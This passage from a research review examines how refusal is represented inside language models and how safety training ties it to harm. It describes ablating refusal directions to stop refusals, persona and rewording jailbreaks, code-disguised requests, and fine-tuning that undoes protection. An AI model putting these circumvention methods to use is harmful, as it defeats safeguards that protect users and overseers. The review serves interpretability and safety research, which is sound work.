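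However, pushing the activation along the original direction by nearly its own length gave 97% of the wrong answers a refusal opening, but turned only 30% into refusals. In the rest, Qwen still went on to answer. Starting the reply with the refusal phrase, without changing any activations, produced about the same share of refusals, so most of the direction's effect seems to come from the first token.

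This is the clearest case of a refusal direction that works as an output switch, but the finding may not apply to refusal in general. The SAE captured only about half of the variance in these activations, and Kazei ran causal tests only on the feature for the opening word. Kazei also left open whether the direction overlaps with the one for safety refusals.

### Cones of refusal directions

The directions in these studies differ because the models refuse for different reasons. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, shows that many directions can control refusal even when all the refused requests are harmful.

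If $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the cone they define contains every combination

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

except zero. Two directions give a quarter of a plane, and three give a solid corner. The coefficients can't be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction would be expected to reduce refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for cones by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights fixed. They scored each direction on how well adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, how well ablating it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones, and how little ablating it changed ordinary answers. At each step, they scored the cone's basis directions and random directions between them, adjusted the basis, and made its directions perpendicular again.

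The cones had up to five dimensions and came from models in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions weakened as the cones gained dimensions. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams have more room for perpendicular directions.

A single unit can produce a cone of refusal directions, so a five-dimensional cone need not contain five mechanisms or five reasons for refusing. Suppose a model's only unit has the read vector (0.6, 0.8), and the model refuses when the unit's input exceeds 1.8. A harmful request has the activation (2, 2), so the input is 2.8. Ablating the first number leaves an input of 1.6, and ablating the second leaves 1.2, so either ablation stops the refusal. Adding 4 to the first or second number of a harmless request at (0, 0) gives an input of 2.4 or 3.2, so either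 addition causes a refusal. Ablating any direction between these two also stops the refusal of the harmful request, and adding a vector of length 4 in that direction also makes the model refuse the harmless one.

#### What representational independence adds

Two directions are representationally independent if ablating one doesn't affect the other at any layer, which is a stricter condition than being perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that nearly met this condition, each generally less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together reduced refusal further, whereas combining standard directions from different layers didn't. This is good evidence that the nearly independent directions capture different contributions to refusal.

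The directions could still be different inputs to the same output. In the example with one unit, the two numbers don't influence each other, but both cause refusal through that unit. The researchers also optimized all the directions toward the same target replies, and noted that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues found that quite different refusal vectors act through mostly the same connections, which also fits a shared output.

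### Persona

A model's persona, the character it adopts in a conversation, may also affect refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li steered Llama 3.1 8B along a direction for a compliant persona. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 97% to 2%, but more than half of the replies were degenerate, so the model didn't simply switch from refusing to helping. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was only −0.18, so the steering probably didn't work by directly cancelling the refusal direction.

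Zhong and Li concluded that earlier layers compute a refusal signal and persona then controls whether it reaches the reply. If so, persona affects the refusal text but not the signal itself. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 97%, but this is weak evidence because they had added the direction at that same layer. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, and this restored refusals to 86%, while removing a random direction left them at 2%. So something besides harm can affect whether a model refuses, but the effect of steering may be much stronger than any that occurs in ordinary use.

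### Several inputs to one output

A direction shared by all refusals could be a switch at the output stage, with separate paths leading to it for harm, missing knowledge and vagueness. Those paths could still be readouts, so a shared direction doesn't rule out a readout of harm earlier in the model.

Imagine a network with three units that read harm, missing knowledge and vagueness, and all write along the same refusal direction:

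| Request | Refusal signal | Signal with harm ablated | Signal with refusal direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a bomb | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| An unknown person's sport | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "How do I fix it?" | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ablating the refusal direction stops all three refusals, as it would if the direction were a switch with arbitrary triggers. But harm alone determines whether this network refuses to give instructions for a bomb. To find out why the model is refusing, you have to look at the computation upstream of the shared direction, which indicates only that it is refusing.

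The evidence from Haiku fits this picture fairly well, since harmful requests and unfamiliar names activate different features but both lead to an apology. The ablations by Joad and colleagues suggest that some of the output is shared in other models too, but probably not all of it. Many knowledge and ability refusals survived the ablations in Gemma, and the directions affected the reasons for refusing as well as the decision to refuse.

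However, the reply fits almost any result if every trigger counts as a concept, since even a unit that responds to the word "kill" would then be a readout of that word. The reply supports the readout hypothesis only if the path for harmful requests responds to changes in harm when the wording stays the same, and the results of Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiments on this differed between models.

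It also makes the readout hypothesis less useful. If several concepts feed the refusal direction, engineers can't treat a high projection as a detection of harm. They also can't infer from a mistaken refusal that the model misclassified the request as harmful, since an unrecognized name or an unclear question might have caused it.

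## What safety training adds to a model that already represents harm

Post-training determines which concepts, words or formats lead to a refusal. It might connect a concept of harm learned in pretraining to a new output, as Anthropic's researchers suspect happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or strengthen a connection that the base model already has. In both cases, refusal would be a readout of harm. But post-training might also build a mechanism that responds to any feature that separates the harmful requests in its training data from the harmless ones, and alarming words may be enough to separate them.

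### Refusals before safety training

Base models already refuse some harmful requests. A 2024 forum study tested base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful instructions, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

A base model may refuse harmful requests because it predicts how a written dialogue would continue, and an assistant in that dialogue would probably refuse. Gemma and Qwen may also have learned from ChatGPT's refusals in their pretraining data. LLaMA 1 also refused, although its data predates ChatGPT, and its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of its chat version.

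Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for the parts of three base models that produce these refusals. They trained a mask to divide the MLP units into two sets, one that would refuse harmful requests on its own and one that would comply with them. The refusing set contained less than 1% of the units. On a separate collection of harmful prompts, the full base models refused 16–48%, the refusing set alone refused all of them, and the remaining units refused none.

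These figures don't show that the small set detects harm, because Yu and colleagues optimized the mask to produce this division, and a set of units that made the model refuse every prompt would also score 100% on harmful ones. Repeated searches at the same stage of training found sets that overlapped by only 26% on average, so finding different units after post-training doesn't mean that training replaced the mechanism.

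Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to units they had found to contribute to refusals in the base model. Compared with ordinary safety training, this lowered the harmfulness score by 63% and refusals of benign requests by 58%, averaged over three models and two training methods. Safety training can therefore work by changing units that already contribute to refusals, although ordinary training may not work this way.

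### Directions from base and chat models

The forum study also applied refusal directions from chat models to base models. In Gemma and Qwen, adding the chat model's direction made the base model refuse more often, and ablating it nearly eliminated refusals. The researchers concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism these models already had. The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear, since adding a direction caused refusals but ablating it didn't prevent them.

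Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse transfer, from base to chat models, in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They computed each refusal direction from 128 harmful AdvBench prompts and 128 harmless Alpaca prompts, then applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison, they took a third direction from a model that other developers had trained from the same base by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example responses.

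| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction hardly affected refusals in the chat model. The base model's truth direction transferred much better. On six sets of statements, adding it changed the chat model's answers about as effectively as adding the chat model's own. So some directions from the base model remain useful after post-training.

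However, the base model's refusal direction only partly controlled refusals in the base model itself. Adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but ablating it reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. Because the base model answered most harmful requests, the difference in means mostly compared harmful and harmless requests that it answered. As in the toy example with four groups of prompts, this mainly gives a direction for harm, not for refusal. Adding such a direction could still cause refusals if the base model's refusals depend on harm. The two models also used different prompt formats, and the chosen direction came from the fourth-to-last token in the base model and the last token in the chat model.

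The failure to transfer is therefore weaker evidence for a new mechanism than it seems. The SFT model's direction worked fairly well in Instruct, even though different developers trained them. Similar training data could explain this, or the shared base model might have made some directions easier to use for refusal.

The results also varied between models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating the base model's direction reduced the chat model's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by ablating the chat model's own direction. This looks like a partial success, though Du and colleagues counted it as a failed transfer. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the base model's direction only reduced refusals from 98% to 87%.

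The two studies seem to contradict each other on Gemma, because the chat model's direction controlled the base model, but the base model's direction did not control the chat model. Both results are possible if the base model's later layers can already turn the chat model's direction into a refusal, while its activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly along other directions. Post-training might then have made the existing refusal output respond more reliably to harm.

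### The OLMo-3 checkpoints

Reblitz-Richardson used released checkpoints from throughout OLMo-3-7B's training to follow both moral concepts and refusal. The moral subspace, found by comparing moral with neutral text, formed early. Its cosine similarity to the subspace at the end of pretraining was 0.869 after 1,000 steps and eventually reached 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later stages of post-training left it almost unchanged.

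The corresponding refusal direction in the base model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. The two are weakly related, since the 95th percentile for random directions matched to the activations was 0.070. Noisy estimates don't explain the low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The similarity also stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints from a late stage of pretraining, so the base model's direction wasn't steadily moving toward the chat model's during that stage.

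| | Moral subspace | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with its form at the end of pretraining | 0.869 rising to 0.999 | 0.93 rising to 1.0 (late checkpoints only) |
| Cosine between base and chat model | 0.757 | 0.155 |

Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the 0.999 for the moral subspace with the 0.155 for refusal, and concludes that post-training largely built the refusal direction from scratch. But the 0.999 only describes changes within pretraining, where the base model's refusal direction also became stable. The fairer comparison is between 0.757 for the moral subspace and 0.155 for refusal. That difference is still large, but part of it may arise because the moral subspace comes from ordinary text and the refusal direction from a template token that a base model is unlikely to use.

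It is also unclear whether the base model's direction represents refusal. Reblitz-Richardson describes the contrast in one place as refused versus answered requests, and in another as harmful versus harmless requests. If the second description is right and the base model answered many of the harmful requests, its direction could mostly represent harm. A cosine of 0.155 would then be unsurprising, since the harm and refusal directions within a single chat model can have a cosine of about 0.1.

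One other measurement does suggest that post-training adds a new output. OLMo's activations varied less along the chat model's refusal direction than along almost any of the random directions used for comparison, while variation along the base model's direction was at the 37th percentile of the random directions. Post-training may have written the refusal signal into a part of the residual stream that the model otherwise used very little.

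### Why a new output can have an old input

The cosine between two refusal directions and the success of transferring one both concern the write vector, the direction that carries the refusal signal. Neither shows what triggers a refusal, which depends on the read vector. Post-training could change either vector without changing the other.

Suppose an activation has four numbers, which represent harm, alarming words, an old refusal signal and a new refusal signal. The base model has one unit that reads harm and writes along the old signal's direction, $u$ = (0, 0, 1, 0). One kind of post-training changes the unit so that it writes along $r$ = (0, 0, 0, 1) instead, and changes the later layers so that $r$ triggers refusal and $u$ has no effect. Another kind leaves the unit writing along $u$ but makes it read alarming words.

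| | Base model | After changing the write vector | After changing the read vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit reads | Harm | Harm | Alarming words |
| Unit writes | $u$ | $r$ | $u$ |
| Cosine with the base model's refusal direction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding $u$ causes a refusal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refuses a calm harmful request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuses a harmless question with alarming words | No | No | Yes |

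Comparing the base and chat models' directions can give the wrong answer about whether refusal depends on harm. If safety training changes the write vector, the base model's direction is useless in the chat model, even though refusal still depends only on harm. The direction transfers perfectly if training changes the read vector instead, but refusal then no longer depends on harm at all.

This also explains how a base model can refuse without the chat model's direction. It only needs some path from the prompt to words such as "I can't", perhaps through features for how a particular speaker would reply. Post-training can later build a more reliable path from the same concept of harm. The patching experiment in OLMo, where refusal transfer leveled off near the value for harm alone, is more direct evidence about the input.

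### How training responses change the cues

Researchers can also post-train the same base model in different ways and compare the resulting models' mistakes. If the mistakes differ, post-training must have affected which information refusal uses.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They split each response to a harmful request into a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They trained models on one part or both, keeping the requests the same, and tested them on harmful requests from MaliciousInstruct and on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous.

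| Training response | Llama-3.1-8B: safe prompts answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful prompts answered | Mistral-7B: safe prompts answered | Mistral-7B: harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Leaving the refusal statement out of the training responses greatly reduced refusals of harmless requests, but the models also answered a few more harmful ones. The training requests and the base model's concepts were the same in every condition, so the wording of the responses must have affected how the models learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

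To see which cues mattered, Kim and Kim removed words from the prompts and measured how this changed the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply. They inspected the results by hand for 79 safe XSTest prompts. In the Llama model trained on statements and rationales, the most influential part was an alarming word in 61% of cases and a phrase relevant to the prompt's meaning in only 9%. In the model trained on rationales alone, it was a phrase relevant to the prompt's meaning in 99% of cases.

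The fixed opening seems to matter even when it doesn't mention refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the Llama model answered only 44% of the safe XSTest prompts. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 55%. This is probably because a fixed opening lets the model learn most of the distinction between kinds of reply at the first token. An alarming word in the request is often enough to predict that token, whereas a rationale has to address the particular request.

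In another experiment, they added the refusal statement only when the harmful request contained a chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal". They made five models, each with a different word. Each model answered fewer harmless questions containing its own word than the other four models did. The "shoot" model answered 72% of the harmless questions containing "shoot", while the others answered 88–90%. Some of the differences for other words were only a few questions out of 50, but all were in the same direction.

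This is good evidence that safety training can make refusal depend on a request's words, as the switch hypothesis predicts, even in a model that could represent its meaning. Kim and Kim measured behavior and sensitivity to words but not the refusal direction, so the words might trigger refusal directly or make the model represent the request as more harmful.

#### Comparing training methods

The training method matters too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models with ordinary SFT, with SFT on responses that reason about safety before deciding, and with ORPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. They measured how often the models answered harmful requests from StrongREJECT, which includes jailbreaks, and how often they refused safe prompts from XSTest.

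| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answered | Llama-3.1-8B: safe refused | Gemma-2-9B: harmful answered | Gemma-2-9B: safe refused | Qwen3-8B: harmful answered | Qwen3-8B: safe refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
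| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Compared with ordinary SFT, training with reasoning and training with ORPO made all three models answer fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer safe ones. A difference in caution can't explain this, because a more cautious model would answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more safe ones. Both methods seem to have made refusal depend on better information about harm. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since ORPO needs pairs of responses and so used a different data set, and a model that reasons before answering can work out in writing whether a request is harmful.

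Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods, but the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama, the component with the largest effect on refusal after SFT was an attention head that worked against refusing. After training with reasoning, it was a late MLP that promoted refusal.

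Nguyen and colleagues concluded that training with reasoning makes a model compute refusal in a distinct way. This is plausible, but a model that reasons first may not have computed whether to refuse by the end of the prompt, so a direction measured there may partly reflect when it does so. The error rates are better evidence that the methods changed what refusal depends on.

### Training harm and refusal together

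If post-training normally leaves refusal only loosely connected to the model's representation of harm, training the two together should make refusal more reliable. *HARC* describes an attempt to do this in chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

The researchers first measured how jailbreaks affect the two signals in a late layer of Llama. Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low. Jailbreaks that repeatedly reword a request left the harm signal low and the refusal signal high, but the model still complied. The harm signal usually returned once the model began to write the harmful answer, too late to stop it.

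This suggests that the refusal signal isn't a simple copy of the harm signal, at least as these two directions measure them. However, the separation depends on the layer, with the cosine between the directions highest around layer 12 and lowest in the late layers where the researchers made these measurements.

They then fine-tuned the models with an additional penalty. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harm direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at a later template token and the refusal direction. With a target value $m$, the penalties are

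$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Training penalized the model if either signal was too low on a harmful prompt or above zero on a harmless one. It applied similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that the model could also react to harm it recognized late. Other parts of the training objective rewarded refusing harmful requests and kept ordinary answers close to the original model's.

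Fine-tuning with the coupling penalty reduced the average attack success rate across four types of jailbreak from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. It also reduced mistaken refusals on XSTest from 11% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9% to 2.6% in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced attack success to only 16% in Llama and 26% in Qwen, and raised mistaken refusals to 24% and 34%. The original models therefore seem to have contained information about harm that their refusals weren't using well.

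Each formula in the penalty adds two separate terms, so training can satisfy it by raising or lowering the harm and refusal signals independently. The penalty therefore doesn't directly make refusal depend on harm, despite the method's name. A model that raised both signals in response to alarming words could have a low penalty on many training prompts. To test for a causal link, researchers would have to change the harm signal in the fine-tuned model and check whether the refusal signal also changes.

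The method also depends on an existing harm signal. It had much less effect on jailbreaks that disguise a request as computer code, lowering their success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama. These prompts had activated neither direction before fine-tuning, and they stayed close to the benign prompts afterward. The new connection was also fragile, since further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection.

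### Building refusal again without the old directions

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to make refusal depend less on any one direction. A fail-closed system refuses when one of its parts breaks. Ordinary chat models are fail-open, because removing one direction is often enough to stop them refusing.

The training repeats three steps:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
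2. Ablate it, together with all the directions from earlier rounds, while the model processes harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway, while keeping its answers to benign prompts close to the original model's.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span all the refusal directions found so far, the ablation is

$$x' = x - Q Q^{\top} x$$

After ten rounds of training, Coalson and Hong tested five models against six types of jailbreak. The jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1–11.1% for four other training methods, although the difference from the best of these wasn't statistically significant. In Llama-3-8B, ablating all ten directions raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to only 1%. When training ablated only the newest direction in each round, removing all ten raised that share from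 0% to 97%. Having many refusal directions therefore isn't enough to make a model robust, since they may all depend on the same mechanism.

The 1% figure has another possible explanation. During training, Coalson and Hong ablated directions only on harmful prompts, so refusal was the correct response whenever directions were ablated. The model might have learned to refuse whenever these directions were missing. Ablating the same ten directions on benign prompts would show whether its refusals still depend on the request. The jailbreak results don't have this problem, because those tests used no ablation.

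If the models learned to refuse by other paths, their information about harm wasn't confined to the original refusal directions. Ordinary post-training would then connect that information to only a few of the outputs it could use. But the new paths may not all respond to harm equally well. After the training, Llama-2-7B answered 46% of a sample of safe XSTest prompts, down from 72%, while Llama-3-8B answered 92%, down from 98%. These figures may overstate how well the models handle safe prompts, because the training data included other prompts from the same collection. At least in Llama-2, some of the added protection probably came from responding more strongly to wording that merely sounds dangerous.

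## How to tell whether a refusal direction takes its meaning from harm concepts

Safety training can tie refusal to harm, to alarming words or to both. To find out which happened in a particular model, we first need to know what would make a direction mean "this request is harmful" and not just "refuse". Philosophers have studied the same problem in simpler signals, such as lanterns, animal calls and neural activity.

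### Signals that describe and signals that command

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis described a sender who can see the state of the world but can only send signals, and a receiver who can act but sees only the signals. In one of his examples, from the American Revolution, the sexton of a Boston church would hang one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere would prepare the right defense.

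Two lanterns could mean "the British are coming by sea" or "prepare for an attack by sea". According to *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020), Lewis thought the meaning depended on whether the sexton or Revere has more discretion. If the sexton only reports what he sees and Revere decides what to do, the signal is indicative, meaning that it describes the world. If the sexton decides what should happen and Revere carries it out, the signal is imperative, or a command.

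In a chat model, the earlier layers would be the sender and the later layers the receiver. The refusal direction would work more like a command if a high projection onto it always led to a refusal, and more like a description if a high projection could lead to a refusal, a warning or a safer alternative, depending on the rest of the conversation.

Transformers fit Lewis's model only to some degree. Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out that a receiver inside an organism isn't simply everything downstream of a signal, and that neurons transform information as well as passing it on. Transformers are similar, and all their layers also share one residual stream.

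### When "harmful" and "refuse" describe the same state

Another way to classify signals is by the information they carry. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes a proposal by Kevin Zollman in which an indicative signal carries perfect information about the state of the world but not about the act, while an imperative signal carries perfect information about the act but not about the state.

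The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once you know $Y$. Suppose a model's refusal signal is either high or low, and it is high on 50 requests out of 100. What it carries information about depends on which requests are in the collection:

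| Requests with a high signal | Requests with a low signal | Information about harm | Information about refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful, all refused | 50 harmless, all answered | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 25 harmful and 25 unanswerable, all refused | 50 harmless, all answered | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| 50 harmful, 25 refused and 25 answered with a warning | 50 harmless, all answered | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |

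In the collection with unanswerable questions, a quarter of the requests are harmful, so the uncertainty about whether a request is harmful is 0.81 bits. A low signal rules out harm, but a high signal, which occurs on half of the requests, leaves a 50% chance of harm, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, so the signal provides 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits of information about harm.

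When a model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, as with the prompts that Arditi and colleagues used, "harmful" and "refuse" describe the direction equally well. Prompts that separate harm from refusal are more informative, such as harmless questions that the model declines because they are unanswerable, or harmful requests that it answers with a warning.

This ambiguity is common in simple signals. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) notes that the signals that evolve in Lewis's model seem to be hybrids of assertions and commands, as Lewis had observed.

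Ruth Millikan argued that some signals are both descriptive and directive. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995), she starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. A list used for shopping is directive, because if it doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag. If the list is used as an inventory, it is descriptive, because the mistake is then in the list.

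A hen's food call is directive because it brings the chicks to her, and descriptive because it benefits them only if there is food there. The chicks respond to the call directly, without first combining a belief about food with a desire to eat. Millikan therefore considers such signals more primitive than separate descriptions and commands, which an animal can use only if it can combine them by inference.

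The refusal direction could be a signal of this kind, with a meaning close to "harmful request, so refuse". It would then be a mistake to ask whether it means "harmful" or "refuse". But Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations have both kinds of content, the theories behind Millikan's account imply that all representations do. If that is right, calling the refusal direction a hybrid does not distinguish it from other representations, and we would still need to know whether harm sets its value.

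#### Signals whose parts have no meaning of their own

Chen also studied a game in which each signal has two parts. In some solutions, one part encodes a fact, and the other indicates whether the receiver can act on that fact immediately or must consider something else first. This resembles a model with separate directions for harm and refusal.

However, each part has a fixed meaning by itself in only 8 of the game's 24 optimal solutions. In the other 16, at least one part does not, although the sender and receiver still coordinate perfectly. Simulated agents that learned an optimal solution reached one of the 8 about a third of the time. So even a model that refused exactly the right requests might have no single direction that means "harmful".

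### What it takes to represent harm

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding proposed criteria for when part of a language model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behavior. "Robust" means that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt the behavior.

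The requirement that the system use the information is the hardest to check. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which you could use to find your way or to soak up spilled milk. Soaking up milk uses the paper but not the information on it. Similarly, steering along a refusal direction shows that later layers respond to it, but not that they use it as information about harm.

Yetman and Harding disagree about misrepresentation. Harding follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in thinking that correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones should explain failure. Yetman replies that someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Similarly, a model could correctly represent a request as harmful and still answer it because later layers handle the signal badly.

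A readout can also produce a refusal when the model misclassifies a harmless request as harmful. But if we explain every mistaken refusal this way, none could count against the readout hypothesis. Researchers therefore need a way to measure whether the model represents a request as harmful that doesn't depend on whether it refuses, such as the reply inversion task.

#### Triggers and commands

Even a direction that only produces refusals might not represent a command. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026), Ward distinguishes directive representations from triggers, which reliably cause one behavior. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but Ward argues the neuron doesn't represent the command "contract". A state in a monkey's premotor cortex does represent grasping if it can produce a grasp with different fingers or from different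 starting positions, depending on the object.

For refusal, the outcome might be that the user doesn't get harmful help. A model could achieve this by apologizing, changing the subject or giving a safe version of the answer. If researchers blocked the usual apology and the refusal direction still led the model to withhold help another way, the direction would represent a command in Ward's sense. If it only made the model more likely to write "I'm sorry", it would be a trigger. Kazei's direction in Qwen3-1.7B was close to a trigger, since it usually produced the opening words of a refusal without an actual refusal.

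This distinction concerns the direction's downstream effects. A trigger could still be a readout of harm if harm alone determined when it was active.

### Four tests

These ideas suggest four tests of whether a refusal direction takes its meaning from harm:

| Test | What researchers change | Result that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm test | Harm features, with the wording held fixed | The refusal projection stays the same |
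| Cue test | Wording, topic or format, with represented harm held fixed | The refusal projection changes |
| Belief test | What the model has learned about whether something is harmful, with the request held fixed | The model's judgment of harm changes but the refusal projection doesn't |
| Use test | The refusal projection, during a task other than refusing | Judgments of harm don't follow the projection |

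Lee, Breck and Arditi ran a version of the harm test on borderline prompts and found that adding features for particular harms raised the refusal projection. Failing this test is meaningful only if the intervention removed the information about harm. A model may have backup features, or may have computed the refusal signal before the layer where the intervention is made. Researchers should therefore check that the model can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

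The cue test has to account for wording that changes the model's representation of harm, as softer wording seemed to do in Karne's experiment with Gemma. To isolate the direct effect of wording, researchers can change the words while resetting the harm signal to its original value. If the refusal projection still changes, the effect must have come through another path, which could include a part of the harm representation that their measure missed.

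The belief test is needed as well as the harm test because what looks like a harm feature could be a fixed list of dangerous topics. Activating such a feature would cause refusals, so the direction would pass the harm test. But if the model then learned that some unlisted substance was a poison, its refusals wouldn't change. The belief test bears most directly on causal independence, one of the five things that "stored separately from the world model" could mean.

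The use test checks whether later layers use the direction as a description of the request or as a command to refuse. The refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues studied mostly failed this test in the reply inversion task. They could still be readouts of harm concepts, because passing the other three tests would show that harm determines their value.

### Three imagined models

Suppose $h$ is how harmful a model represents a request to be, $w$ is how alarming its words are, $R$ is the projection onto the refusal direction, and $J$ is the model's answer when asked how harmful the request is. Three models compute $R$ and $J$ differently:

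| | Refusal projection | Judgment of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | $R = h$ | $J = R$ |
| Switch keyed to alarming words | $R = w$ | $J = h$ |
| Mixed case | $R = 0.6h + 0.4w$ | $J = 0.5h + 0.5R$ |

On typical test prompts, $h$ and $w$ are both 2 for harmful requests and both 0 for harmless ones. All three models then give $R = J = 2$ for harmful requests and $R = J = 0$ for harmless ones, so the models look identical.

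The tests separate them. Each starts from a harmless request in calm language, with $h = w = 0$:

| Test | Intervention | Readout | Switch | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Raise $h$ by 2 | $R$ rises by 2 | No change in $R$ | $R$ rises by 1.2 |
| Cue | Raise $w$ by 2 | No change in $R$ | $R$ rises by 2 | $R$ rises by 0.8 |
| Belief | Teach the model that a substance in the request is a poison | $R$ rises by 2 | No change in $R$ | $R$ rises by 0.6 |
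| Use | Raise $R$ by 2 | $J$ rises by 2 | No change in $J$ | $J$ rises by 1 |

In the belief test, the new fact raises $h$ by 2 in the readout and switch cases. I assume that half of $h$ in the mixed case comes from fixed associations with familiar topics, which the new fact doesn't affect, so $h$ rises by only 1 in that case.

Refusals alone would be misleading in the mixed case. Suppose the model refuses when $R$ is above 1. It would refuse a calm harmful request ($R = 1.2$) and answer a harmless question with alarming words ($R = 0.8$), as it would if the direction were a readout. But it wouldn't refuse the request involving the new poison ($R = 0.6$), which is what we'd expect from a switch. Measuring the projection shows that harm and wording both contribute, and by how much.

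### Changing what a model knows

The belief test has had less attention than the others. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) describe one relevant experiment in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They wanted models to refuse hazardous biology questions without also refusing ordinary ones. They trained models to refuse the hazardous questions, but to answer them when a special marker token came just before the answer. Users can't insert the marker there, so the model should refuse their hazardous questions.

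Learning the answers made refusals more selective. Qwen2.5-14B refused 97 of 166 standard virology questions after ordinary refusal training, but only 33 after training that included the marked answers.

To test whether knowledge was responsible, Lee and colleagues randomly varied the share of marked answers that were correct, using five levels from 30% to 100% with five training runs each. They measured selectivity as

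$$1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on benign questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}$$

A model that refuses 80% of hazardous questions and 20% of benign ones would have a selectivity score of 0.75. Across the 24 runs the researchers kept, selectivity rose with the model's accuracy on hazardous questions when the marker was present, with a rank correlation of 0.54. They concluded that the model refuses according to the answer it would give.

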